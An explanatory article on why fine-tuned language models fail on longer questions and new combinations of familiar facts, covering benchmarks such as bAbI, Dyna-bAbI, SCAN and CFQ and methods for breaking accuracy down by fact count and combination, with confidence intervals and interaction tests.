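# Why fine-tuned language models fail on longer questions and new combinations of facts, and how their errors are analysed

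## What does it mean for a model to combine facts in a new way?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it. Developers set the weights by training, in which they run the program on a large amount of text and adjust the weights each time to make the word that actually came next a little more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples of a particular task or of new facts. A bank, for instance, might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand customer questions paired with the right answers.

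By the usual measure fine-tuning works well, and the model ends up answering almost every question of the kind it practised on. Yet the same model can go wrong when a question needs one more fact, or combines familiar facts in a way that none of the examples did. Researchers call the ability to answer correctly when familiar elements appear in a combination absent from training compositional generalisation. People do this all the time. In an example from *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026), someone who knows what "jump twice" and "turn" mean will understand "turn twice" without being taught it.

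### A story with two facts

Take a very short story and a question about it: "Mary picked up the ball. Mary went to the kitchen. Where is the ball?"

A reader needs both sentences to work out where the ball is, because the first puts the ball in Mary's hands and the second puts Mary in the kitchen. These two sentences are the question's supporting facts, the statements from which its answer follows. If "John went to the garden" came between them, it would be part of the story but not a supporting fact. The number of supporting facts is the usual measure of how complex the reasoning is.

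Stories of this kind come from bAbI, a set of twenty toy tasks that Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. A small simulator moves characters and objects between rooms, writes a sentence for each event, and uses its record of where everything is to produce the correct answer. The vocabulary is only about 150 words. Because the simulator tracks everything, researchers can tell exactly which facts each question needs, which is seldom possible with text that people wrote for other purposes.

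Researchers test what a model has learned with questions they kept out of its training. The simplest way to get these is to shuffle a large collection of examples and hold some back. The test questions are then new but follow the same patterns as the training questions. For example, a model trained on questions about Mary and the ball might be tested on "Sandra took the milk. Sandra went to the garden. Where is the milk?"

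A model that has learned how carrying works will pass, but so will one that uses a much shallower rule. It can find the sentence that mentions the object, take the name at its start, and report the place in the last sentence that begins with that name. This rule always works in stories this simple, so the two models can't be told apart by their scores. Sometimes the overlap between training and test data is more direct. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) describes a test on an artificial language in which nearly 96% of a million test items were the strings "a" and "aa", both already in the training data. The comment adds that a memorising model can also benefit when only pieces of strings are shared.

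For decades, researchers relied on random splits, which divide a dataset into training and test examples at random. The review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) reports that models with near-perfect scores on random splits sometimes fail drastically when the test requires another form of generalisation. The original bAbI tasks had only random-split test sets.

Now change one sentence: "Mary picked up the ball. Then she went to the kitchen. Where is the ball?"

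The answer is the same and there are still two supporting facts, but their make-up is different. Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Dyna-bAbI*, a later test-bed that extends these stories, call this make-up the support composition: the set of kinds of event and kinds of wording in a question's supporting facts. The first version contains a picking-up event and a movement. The second contains both of these and a pronoun. Suppose that the training data include pronouns, but only in stories about where people are:

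| Story and question | Support composition | In training? |
|---|---|---|
| Mary picked up the ball. Mary went to the kitchen. Where is the ball? | picking up, moving | yes |
| Mary was in the garden. Then she went to the kitchen. Where is Mary? | moving, pronoun | yes |
| Mary picked up the ball. Then she went to the kitchen. Where is the ball? | picking up, moving, pronoun | no |

The last row is a new combination of familiar parts. The shallow habit fails on it because no sentence that begins with "Mary" mentions a place.

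Tamari and colleagues give each training task *i* a concept set *C<sub>i</sub>*, which lists its kinds of event, wording and question. They require the test set's concepts to equal the union of all the *C<sub>i</sub>* but differ from every single *C<sub>i</sub>*. The model has therefore met each concept in training, but no one training task combined them all.

Testing a model on a held-out combination is fair only if its training data determines the right answer. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, illustrate the problem with the English adjective "asleep". One can write "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat", so a learner that has seen a new adjective only after "is" cannot know whether it can also go before a noun.

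They found the same problem in COGS, a benchmark in which a model turns sentences into logical formulas. Their small model, trained from scratch, scored 0.99 on a test drawn the same way as the training data. It scored 0.98 when names it had seen only on their own appeared as subjects and objects. It scored 0.00 when phrases such as "on the table", which had only described objects in training, described subjects instead. Jabbar and colleagues argue that the training data never settled whether such phrases could describe subjects. On a revised version of the benchmark, a model first trained on ordinary English reached 0.76, probably because ordinary English has many such sentences. The example of Mary's pronoun seems to avoid this problem, at least for a pretrained model, because ordinary English leaves little doubt about who "she" is.

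### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Some questions need facts that no story supplies. For example, answering "When was Ana's closest friend born?" requires two facts, such as that Ana's closest friend is Ben and that Ben was born in 1990. Each fact used is one step, or hop, so this is a two-hop question. Ben is called the bridge entity because he links the two facts, although the question doesn't name him.

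Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, write a single fact as a triple (*e*₁, *r*₁, *e*₂), made up of a starting entity, a relation, and the entity it leads to. Two facts can be chained when the second starts at the entity where the first ends, so (*e*₁, *r*₁, *e*₂) and (*e*₂, *r*₂, *e*₃) together give the two-hop fact (*e*₁, *r*₁, *r*₂, *e*₃). If Ana's closest friend is Ben, and Ben was born in 1990, then *e*₁ is Ana, *r*₁ is "closest friend", *e*₂ is Ben, *r*₂ is "year of birth" and *e*₃ is 1990. The question about the ball has the same structure, because it links the ball to Mary and Mary to the kitchen.

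The two examples differ in where the facts are. Mary's story is in the prompt, the text the model receives with the question. Fine-tuning on such stories teaches the model a way of answering, while the facts change with every story. Ana's question can come without a story, and then the model has to get both facts from its weights, which must have stored them during earlier training or fine-tuning. An error can therefore have different causes in each case. A model that gets the ball's location wrong had both facts in the prompt, but a model that gets the birth year wrong may never have stored one of the facts, or may have stored both and failed to combine them.

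Experiments that keep the facts the same but change where they appear show how much their location matters. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented people and cities that could not have been in any model's earlier training data. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models on such facts, with each fact in a separate training example.

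The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. But they did no better than chance when they had to give the birthplace of Russ's spouse in a single pass, meaning without writing out intermediate steps. They mostly succeeded when they could write out the intermediate step first, which researchers call chain of thought. They could also answer in a single pass when both facts were in the same prompt.

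Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, saw a similar gap on a different kind of inference. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities, with the name first, and tested whether it could name the celebrity from the description. The model was almost always right when the whole data set was in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on the same sentences. The prompt's advantage was smaller on a richer set of interconnected facts, and it nearly disappeared on the hardest questions in that set.

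After ordinary fine-tuning, a model can often state a new fact but fail to combine it with others. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, November 2026) reports on models of seven to eight billion weights that had learned a changed fact, such as a person's new citizenship. The models could state the new fact 97–100% of the time, but after ordinary fine-tuning they answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions that used it as a first step. For example, a model might correctly say that a person is now a citizen of Japan but, when asked for the head of state of that person's country, name the head of state of the old one. Shi designed a different fine-tuning method that makes the model store the new fact in the form in which it reads it, and this raised the share of correct two-hop answers to 62–71%. The same models had reached 51–54% on the same chains with the facts they knew before.

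### Rules and phrase books

Researchers who study the mind have long asked why a model would fail on new combinations. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued against networks of simple connected units, the ancestors of today's language models, as a theory of thought. They asked readers to imagine learning English from an enormous phrase book. Someone who learned this way could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each page can be learned without the others. In contrast, real speakers who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John.

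Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. They explained it by supposing that thoughts, like sentences, have parts, and that the mind works on the parts. They argued that a network might happen to handle both sentences, but nothing in its design would make it do so.

Researchers now frame the contrast as two hypotheses about a trained model. Under systematic generalisation, the model applies one rule to every combination the rule covers, including those absent from its training data. Under memorised generalisation, it can answer new questions only to the extent that they resemble fragments of its training data.

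These two possibilities would lead to different errors. If the model applies a rule, it should do about as well on the story with "she" as on the story with "Mary", since both need two facts and it can follow pronouns elsewhere. It may still make more mistakes on longer questions, but an unfamiliar combination alone should make little difference. If the model relies on fragments, its errors should be concentrated where the combination is unfamiliar, and they can look absurd to a person. For example, it might answer correctly about the ball when the story says "Mary" but not when it says "she", even though it answers correctly about Mary herself in both cases. More examples of a new combination should then help gradually, whereas a model that had learned the rule would need very few.

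Lake and Baroni ran this test on neural networks with SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands that a network must translate into actions (*Generalization without Systematicity*, 2017). The paper is now of historical interest, because its networks were small recurrent ones, which read a command word by word, and were trained from scratch. The best network got 99.8% of the test commands right when the commands were split at random into training and test sets. When the test commands called for longer action sequences than any in training, the best result was 20.8%.

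In the experiment closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, the networks were trained on "jump" only on its own, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of phrase. They were then tested on commands such as "jump twice", and the best network got 1.2% of these right. In the same experiment with "turn left", the score was 90.3%, probably because the turning action also occurs in other commands, such as "walk left", so the training data already included it in many contexts.

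The errors fit the fragment hypothesis better than the rule hypothesis. When Lake and Baroni added some "jump" phrases to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose from 38.3% with eight examples to 77.8% with sixteen and 88.4% with thirty-two. They wrote that a system that worked by rule would behave in an "all-or-nothing" way. Even the successful "turn left" network made odd mistakes. It got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong, and all 45 of its errors in the run they examined were pairs of commands in which one half was plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice".

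Researchers still dispute whether any network has met the 1988 challenge. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a special training regime produced human-like systematicity in a neural network. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that network in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026). They found that it struggled with rules only slightly different from those in its training, and was unsystematic even on many problems like those it was trained on.

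They also point out that the original argument was about more than behaviour. If a language had exactly four sentences, a system could use it perfectly by storing a list of them, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four and never just three. Work on language models mostly uses "systematic" in the weaker, behavioural sense, because tests can only measure behaviour, and the definition above does too.

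Transformers, the type of network that underlies today's language models, show the old pattern in newer tests. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained seven small transformers to find a series of moves that turns one grid of digits into another. The largest model solved 79.6% of an ordinary held-out test, 55.3% of a set built so that the effects of the moves overlap and cancel, and 15.8% of the hardest third of that set, where solutions take nine to twelve moves.

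Longer solutions do not account for the whole gap, because it remained among problems no longer than those in training. A single average would not have shown this, so researchers who want to explain such errors record the number of steps a question needs separately from how its parts combine.

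## How is accuracy broken down by number of facts and by combination?

To separate the effect of length from the effect of combination, researchers sort the test questions into cells. The questions in a cell need the same number of supporting facts and share a support composition, and researchers measure the model's accuracy separately for each cell. This only works if the test contains enough questions of each sort, so the preparation starts before the model is trained.

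### Designing the test

Every element of the test has to appear somewhere in training. Otherwise a wrong answer may only mean that the model was not trained on a particular word or kind of event. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image recognition models to name properties of a pictured object, such as its size, shape and colour. None could handle pictures with a value that was absent from training, such as a new colour. Almost all were perfect on combinations that had appeared in training, and accuracy on new combinations of familiar values mostly fell in between.

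The designer then chooses which combinations to hold out of training. In the training stories that Tamari and colleagues generated for Dyna-bAbI, pronouns and phrases like "either in the park or the school" occur only in sentences about where people are or go. Other training stories include sentences about picking up, dropping or handing over objects, but these never use pronouns or such phrases, so "Then he dropped the apple" is a new combination.

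The number of facts a question needs, or its length, must also be controlled. By default, the Dyna-bAbI generator mostly produces questions that need one or two facts. Tamari and colleagues therefore used rejection sampling, discarding many of the easy questions until each question type had roughly equal numbers at each length.

A tidier design tests every condition equally often. Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026), in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, put a list of relations among six people in the prompt and asked questions such as "Who is Amber's parent's friend?" They varied the number of relations in the question, its sentence structure, whether the prompt used English words or arbitrary letters, and whether the model had to name the person or write a formula for the phrase. This made 32 conditions with 40 questions each, or 1,280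 questions per model. The naming and formula tasks had the same mix of question lengths, so length could not explain a difference in accuracy between them.

This design is harder to use for facts in the weights, because the researchers must control everything the model reads in its original training. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, did this by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six details, such as a birthday and an employer, plus a friend and an enemy. The training text gave everyone's individual facts, but only one group also appeared in passages that joined two facts. The other group was held out from those passages. Friends and enemies always came from a person's own group, so nobody in the held-out group served as a bridge entity. The researchers then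 fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the first group and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the held-out group.

### Letting an algorithm choose the combinations

In all these designs, people decided what to hold out. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) used an algorithm to decide instead. Their data set, CFQ, consists of 239,357 computer-generated questions, mostly about films, which a model must translate into database queries. The generator builds each question by applying a series of rules, which it records. Keysers and colleagues call each rule an atom and each way of connecting rules a compound. If training includes "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" has familiar atoms in a new compound.

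They measure how far the training and test sets differ with a formula that compares two frequency distributions. If item *k* makes up a share *p<sub>k</sub>* of the training set and *q<sub>k</sub>* of the test set, then

divergence = 1 − Σ<sub>k</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>*<sup>α</sup> *q<sub>k</sub>*<sup>1−α</sup>

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For atoms, Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives weight to how closely the frequencies match. For compounds they set it to 0.1, because they care more about whether a compound occurs in training than about how often. Suppose a single compound makes up the whole test set and a tenth of the training set. The divergence is 0.68 with α at 0.5 but only 0.21 with α at 0.1, so a compound can count as largely familiar at the lower setting even when it makes up only a modest share of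 the training set.

The algorithm starts with empty training and test sets. At each step it adds the example that keeps the atom and compound divergences closest to their targets, and it sometimes removes an example to avoid getting stuck. Keysers and colleagues kept the atom divergence at or below 0.02 and raised the compound divergence as far as they could, to about 0.7. Three kinds of network, all trained from scratch, got 97–99% of the answers right on a random split and 15–19% on these high-divergence splits.

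This method covers far more combinations than anyone could pick by hand, but it gives only one accuracy score for the whole split and no short list of the new combinations. Tamari and colleagues chose their combinations by hand for that reason. The algorithm also reintroduces a difference in length between training and test. In the three CFQ splits, the training queries were on average only 73–84% as long as the test queries.

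Keysers and colleagues examined this problem by comparing many splits of the same data. Compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, and the length ratios for only 11–22%. This is good evidence that length was not the main cause, but it doesn't show how much of the drop on any one split came from length, and the models did make more errors on longer sequences.

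The method also needs a generator that records its rules. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) adapted it to data without such a generator by taking the atoms from the query the model must produce. If "longest" and "river" are atoms, "longest(river)" is a compound. The algorithm swaps examples between training and test until every atom occurs in training at least once.

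### Sorting the questions into cells

The analyst needs each question's supporting facts, which a generator can print. One twenty-line Dyna-bAbI story ends with the question of whether Bill is in the bathroom. After the answer, "yes", the generator lists lines 1, 2, 4, 5 and 15. In lines 1 and 2, Bill and Jeff go to the park and then to the bathroom. In lines 4 and 5, Jeff picks up an apple and drops it. In line 15, Bill gets the apple, so he must still be in the bathroom.

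The question therefore needs five supporting facts. Its support composition contains moving, picking up and dropping, along with two kinds of wording, pronouns and names joined by "and". The analyst works out the support composition of every training question in the same way, then marks this one as seen if it is among them and novel if it is not. It is novel because line 5 uses a pronoun for someone who drops an object.

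A support composition is a set, so order and repetition don't affect it. A story in which Mary moves and then picks up the ball has the same composition as one in which she picks it up and then moves three times. A four-fact test question can therefore count as seen even if its composition appeared in training only in two-fact questions. This is one reason to record the number of facts separately.

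When questions do not come from a generator, researchers have to work out the supporting facts from the questions themselves. *SpatialChain* (2026), which tests models on questions about the positions of objects in pictures, inferred the number of spatial relations from the wording of each question. This gave 385 questions with one relation and 509 with several. Five unclear cases had to be sorted by hand. The number of facts does not always predict errors. Accuracy was on average 1.9 points higher on the questions with several relations, probably because the models' main difficulty was seeing each relation correctly.

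For facts in the weights, the analyst counts hops instead of sentences in a story. The check for novelty then covers everything the model read in training, because the combination could have occurred anywhere in that text. In the experiment by Karmim and colleagues, the breakdown for the most successful mix of training text came out like this:

| Question | People from the first group, new to fine-tuning | Held-out people |
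|---|---|---|
| One hop | 99% | 82% |
| Two hops | 76% | 1% |
| Three hops | 1% | 1% |

Averaging the three rows would give 59% for the first group and 28% for the held-out group, but neither figure would describe how the models performed. The models knew most of the individual facts about the held-out people but could not combine any of them. Even for the first group, they succeeded only up to two hops, the longest combination in the training text.

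### Chance levels

A score of 1% in that experiment means that the models were guessing, because guessing gives 1–2%. Some other question types are much easier to guess. In the test by Evelo and colleagues, a model that picks one of the six people at random is right about 17% of the time, while a random formula is almost never right. Guessing on yes–no questions with balanced answers gives 50%. The analyst should therefore compare the accuracy in each cell with the chance level for its question type.

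One common adjustment for guessing is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the accuracy and *c* the chance level. It assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. An accuracy of 60% becomes 52% if the question offers six equally likely rooms, but only 20% if it is a yes–no question. Random guessing cannot explain accuracy well below chance. A model that scores close to zero on yes–no questions, as one did in a Dyna-bAbI cell, must be making the same mistake repeatedly.

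Chance accuracy can also change with length. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) tested models on chains of logical operations on randomly drawn true and false values. A chain of five "and" operations has six values, and its result is true only if all six are true, which happens once in 64 times. Always answering "false" would be right on 98% of these questions, and more often on longer chains. For such cells, the score from always giving the most common answer is a better baseline.

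Researchers usually present these results as a heatmap, a grid in which colour stands for accuracy. Tamari and colleagues used one square for each support composition at each number of facts, and framed in blue the compositions that occurred in training. If a model had learned a general rule, framed and unframed squares for the same number of facts would have about the same colour. Printing the number of questions in each square also helps, because a square with six questions otherwise looks as reliable as one with six hundred.

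### Giving both groups the same lengths

An invented example shows what can go wrong without the breakdown. A model answers 500 questions with seen combinations and 500 with novel ones:

| Combination | Two facts | Four facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 95% of 400 | 75% of 100 | 91% of 500 |
| Novel | 90% of 100 | 60% of 400 | 66% of 500 |
| Gap | 5 points | 15 points | 25 points |

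The overall gap of 25 points between seen and novel questions is larger than the gap at either length because most seen questions are short, most novel ones are long, and the model does worse on long questions of both kinds.

Standardising corrects for this by giving both groups the same mix of lengths. If two-fact and four-fact questions each count for half, accuracy is (95 + 75)/2 = 85% on seen combinations and (90 + 60)/2 = 75% on novel ones, a gap of 10 points. The other 15 points of the raw gap arose because the novel questions were longer on average.

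The accuracy gap between seen and novel questions depends on how question lengths are weighted. With the mix of lengths in the seen questions, 80% of which are short, the gap would be 7 points (91% against 84%). With the mix in the novel questions, it would be 13 points (79% against 66%). Equal weights make sense when the mix of lengths is an accident of the test's design, but long questions should count for more if the model will mostly face them in use. In either case, the weights should be reported with the result.

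Another way to hold length constant is to compare only questions of similar length, as *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) did with logic problems. Among problems with about the same number of premises, accuracy still fell as a measure of logical complexity rose, so the number of premises could not explain the whole decline.

### Intervals for cells and gaps

Splitting a test into cells leaves fewer questions in each, so chance has a larger effect on each score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 standard errors. In the invented example, accuracy on the 100 novel two-fact questions is 90%, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3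 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 84% to 96%.

For the gap between two cells with different questions, the standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. This gives:

| Combination | Two facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | 92.9% to 97.1% | 66.5% to 83.5% |
| Novel | 84.1% to 95.9% | 55.2% to 64.8% |
| Gap | −1.3 to 11.3 points | 5.2 to 24.8 points |

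The interval for the 5-point gap at two facts includes zero, so these data are consistent with no gap. The interval for the 15-point gap at four facts lies wholly above zero. The raw gap of 25 points has an interval of about 20 to 30, but this reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of questions and does not correct for comparing short questions with long ones.

A gap that these data can't distinguish from zero may still be real. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that calculates, among other things, how many questions a test needs to detect a gap of a given size. By the standard formula, a test needs about 430 questions in each cell to detect a true difference between 95% and 90% accuracy four times out of five. The invented test has only 100 novel questions with two facts.

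The simple formula gives a margin of error of zero when a model answers every question correctly. Rao and colleagues, for example, report one score as 100% plus or minus 0 on 50 questions, as if the model could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval, which the library by Chandrahas also provides, works better for cells with few questions or nearly perfect scores. For 50 correct answers out of 50, it runs from about 93% to 100%.

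Both kinds of interval assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same story often aren't. If a model misreads the story, it may get all of them wrong. Miller uses a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation between questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the simple one. If the 100 novel two-fact questions came from only ten stories, their interval could be much wider than the table shows.

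How much the choice of questions matters depends on what the score is for. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the particular questions in a test from accuracy on the wider set of questions like them. Two models can differ clearly on the test questions without differing clearly on the wider set. Accuracy on the wider set is the relevant measure of whether a model learned a rule, because the rule should cover stories that nobody has written yet. Splitting accuracy into cells by number of facts and combination also multiplies the number of comparisons, so some apparent gaps are likely to arise by luck alone.

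### What it means for the gap to grow with length

In the invented example, the gap grows from 5 points at two facts to 15 at four. If that growth is real, an unfamiliar combination lowers the model's accuracy more in a long question than in a short one. A constant gap would suggest that it lowers accuracy by about the same amount at any question length.

The gap differs clearly from zero at four facts and not at two, but this doesn't show that it grows, which would require testing whether the two gaps differ from each other. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* explains this mistake using an experiment on the hormone oxytocin. Oxytocin had a statistically significant effect on how much money people handed over in a game of trust, but not in a similar game without trust. The researchers concluded that it specifically affects trust without testing whether the two effects differed.

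The right test is whether the growth in the gap, which statisticians call an interaction, differs from zero. Here the estimated growth is 15 − 5 = 10 points, and its standard error combines those of all four cells. The interval runs from −1.6 to 21.6, so the data don't establish that the gap grows. Splitting the same 1,000 questions evenly, 250 to a cell, would have narrowed the interval to 0.7 to 19.3 if the accuracies had stayed the same.

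The general form of this calculation is a regression, an equation that predicts accuracy from several variables at once. Let *N* be 1 for a novel combination and 0 for a seen one, and let *L* be 1 for four facts and 0 for two. The example then fits the equation

accuracy = 95 − 5*N* − 20*L* − 10*NL*

The last term is called the interaction because it matters only when a question is both novel and long. For right-or-wrong answers, researchers usually prefer a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds (the number of right answers for each wrong one) and so keeps the predicted accuracy between 0 and 100%. A mixed regression also accounts for differences between individual questions, stories or models that affect many answers at once. NIST recommends this form as one good option and notes that it needs more assumptions than simple averages, though analysts can check some of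 them.

Evelo and colleagues used mixed logistic regressions in this way. Average accuracy over five models fell from 93.0% on questions with two relations to 82.4% on those with five, and they confirmed the negative effect of length with a regression. They also compared one model with a version given extra training in written-out reasoning, and found an interaction between model version and question length. From the shortest questions to the longest, the original model's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 76.9%, while the reasoning version's fell only from 91.9% to 89.1%.

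Comparing odds instead of percentage points can change the answer to whether novelty hurts accuracy more as the number of facts grows. In the invented example, the odds of a correct answer at two facts are 19 to 1 for seen combinations and 9 to 1 for novel ones, so novelty multiplies the odds by 0.47. At four facts the odds are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so novelty multiplies them by 0.50. The gap triples in percentage points, but the odds ratio hardly changes, so the interaction in the logistic regression is close to zero.

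Medical researchers know this problem well. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that when two variables both affect an outcome, the effect of one always varies with the other on an additive scale, such as percentage points, on a multiplicative scale, or on both. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* describes a trial of ultrasound scans for infants' hips. Scans cut the share of infants who had treatment from 97% to 68% when doctors strongly suspected a problem, and from 32% to 28% when their suspicion was moderate. The two reductions are compatible when compared as ratios of the shares, but not when compared in percentage points or odds.

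A language model's accuracy gap can reasonably be measured in percentage points or on the odds scale. Percentage points show how many more errors to expect. On the odds scale, a gap doesn't look small merely because accuracy near 100% leaves little room for a difference. An analyst who reports that a gap grows should say on which scale, and give the accuracy in each cell so that readers can calculate the gap on the other.

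Rao and colleagues compared familiar logical operators, such as "and", with less common ones under invented names, and defined each operator in the prompt. The models were not fine-tuned, and the test used novel operators rather than held-out combinations. Each group had 200 questions at each length. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the accuracy gap between the two groups was 7 points on chains of two operations and 28 on chains of eight. The interval for that 21-point increase is roughly 13 to 29, so the increase is clear in percentage points.

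Measured in odds, the effect of unfamiliar operators on Llama was not clearly larger on long chains than on short ones. Unfamiliar operators multiplied its odds of a correct answer by 0.16 on the short chains and by 0.12 on the long ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first ratio is also very uncertain, because Llama made only three errors on the 200 short chains with familiar operators. The gap in accuracy did not grow with length in every model. For two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, it was at most one percentage point at every length from six to ten operations.

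## What did the breakdown show for a model fine-tuned on simple stories?

The Dyna-bAbI study is the clearest worked example of this kind of breakdown, though it is now dated. Tamari and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2021 and published a revised version in 2022. Their main model was T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million weights, far fewer than today's leading models have. The prompt contained every fact T5 needed.

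### The story world and its gaps

The simulator that Weston and colleagues built for bAbI works like an old text adventure game. Characters can go somewhere, pick up an object, drop it or give it to someone else. A few rules keep the world coherent. For example, a character can't drop an object they don't have, or pick up one that someone else is holding. The commands "joe go playground; bob go office; joe get football" make a story. A simple grammar turns the commands into English and varies the verbs, so "get" may become "picked up", "grabbed" or "took".

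Weston and colleagues designed each task to test one skill, as programmers test one part of a program at a time. They expected later tests to combine the skills. Instead, the benchmark stayed largely the same while models reached near-perfect scores on it. Researchers still use it. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) uses all twenty tasks and warns that their small vocabulary may limit how well a model generalises.

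Tamari and colleagues chose the twelve tasks that deal with who is where and who has what:

| Task | Events | Special wording | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moving | none | Where is a person? |
| 2 | moving, picking up, dropping | none | Where is an object? |
| 3 | moving, picking up, dropping | none | Where was an object before? |
| 5 | moving, picking up, dropping, giving | none | Who gave what to whom? |
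| 6 | moving | none | Is a person in a place? |
| 7 | moving, picking up, dropping, giving | none | How many objects is a person carrying? |
| 8 | moving, picking up, dropping | none | What is a person carrying? |
| 9 | moving | "not" | Is a person in a place? |
| 10 | moving | "either … or" | Is a person in a place? |
| 11 | moving | pronoun | Where is a person? |
| 12 | moving | two names joined by "and" | Where is a person? |
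| 13 | moving | "and" with a pronoun | Where is a person? |

The training data from all twelve tasks includes every event, wording and question, but many combinations never occur. The special wordings appear only in stories where people just move around. Yes–no questions also appear only in these stories, and never with pronouns. Two tasks include giving, but neither has questions about where anyone is. The number of facts needed also varies with the kind of question. Among the questions about places, only those in task 3, about where an object used to be, need three facts.

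### Four sets of questions

Tamari and colleagues made three alternative training sets and one test set from these tasks. The names are theirs:

| Set | Contents | Questions | Average number of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *concat* (training) | the original data for the twelve tasks, joined together | 108,000 | 1.42 |
| *inject* (training) | the same stories, with extra questions about where people and objects are | 368,831 | 1.28 |
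| *diverse* (training) | new stories, with a more even mix of short and long questions | 24,772 | 2.45 |
| *mix* (test) | new stories that can combine any event, wording and question | 6,000 | 3.70 |

The *diverse* stories still use the special wordings only for movement. The *mix* questions need 2.6 times as many facts, on average, as the original training questions. A drop in accuracy from *diverse* to *mix* therefore reflects both length and novelty.

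The researchers also made smaller versions of the sets. One covers the tasks about places and giving (1, 2, 3, 5, 11, 12 and 13), and another covers only tasks 2 and 11, which are about finding objects and understanding pronouns.

### Near-perfect on familiar questions

They first fine-tuned T5 on the original data and tested it in two ways, on new questions from the same tasks and on the mixed questions:

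| Tasks | Same kinds of question as in training | Mixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Seven | 99.8% | 49.6% |
| Twelve | 99.5% | 67.4% |

The two-task version tests the combination in the story about Mary, the ball and "she", and T5 handled it almost perfectly. Its mixed questions needed about two facts on average, as the training questions did. With length held constant, the new combination lowered T5's score by less than two points.

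Other models' scores fell much further. EntNet and STM, two networks designed for tasks like these, scored 72.0% and 67.6% on the same mixed questions, but only 22.2% and 26.7% on the seven-task mix. Unlike T5, they had not first learned from ordinary text. Tamari and colleagues concluded that this earlier training mattered far more than a specialised design.

T5 did better on the twelve-task mix than on the seven-task one, although it combines more tasks. This is probably because the twelve tasks include yes–no, counting and listing questions, some of which are easier to guess or to answer with a simple rule.

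### How much of the fall came from giving?

The poor seven-task score may come from stories in which one person gives something to another. If Jeff goes to the garden and then hands Daniel the milk, a reader can infer the unstated fact that Daniel is in the garden too, because people have to be in the same place to hand things over. None of the original seven tasks has a question that requires this inference.

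Of the 3,000 mixed questions in the seven-task test, 567 have an event of giving among their supporting facts. Tamari and colleagues reported T5's accuracy on these separately. The column for all questions below is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of questions:

| Facts needed | Questions | All questions | Without giving | With giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 334 | 86.8% | 86.8% | none |
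| Two | 833 | 63.9% | 71.8% | 5.1% |
| Three | 1,833 | 36.9% | 44.3% | 15.2% |

T5 correctly answered only 5 of the 99 two-fact questions that involved giving. RoBERTa, which had also first learned from ordinary text, scored about 7% on such questions at both lengths. Both models probably did no better than they would have by guessing one of the rooms in the story.

Across all questions, accuracy falls by 50 points between one-fact and three-fact questions. When the questions about giving are excluded, it still falls by 42.5 points. So this one unfamiliar use of an event accounts for about 7.5 points of the fall, and the rest has some other cause.

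Length is part of that cause, but it can't explain all 42.5 points. The remaining questions still contain other novel combinations, such as a pronoun for someone who picks up an object. The training data also contained only one kind of three-fact question, so "Where is the milk?" was a new kind of question for T5 whenever it needed three facts. Among the questions involving giving, accuracy was higher at three facts than at two, which suggests that unfamiliarity mattered more there than length.

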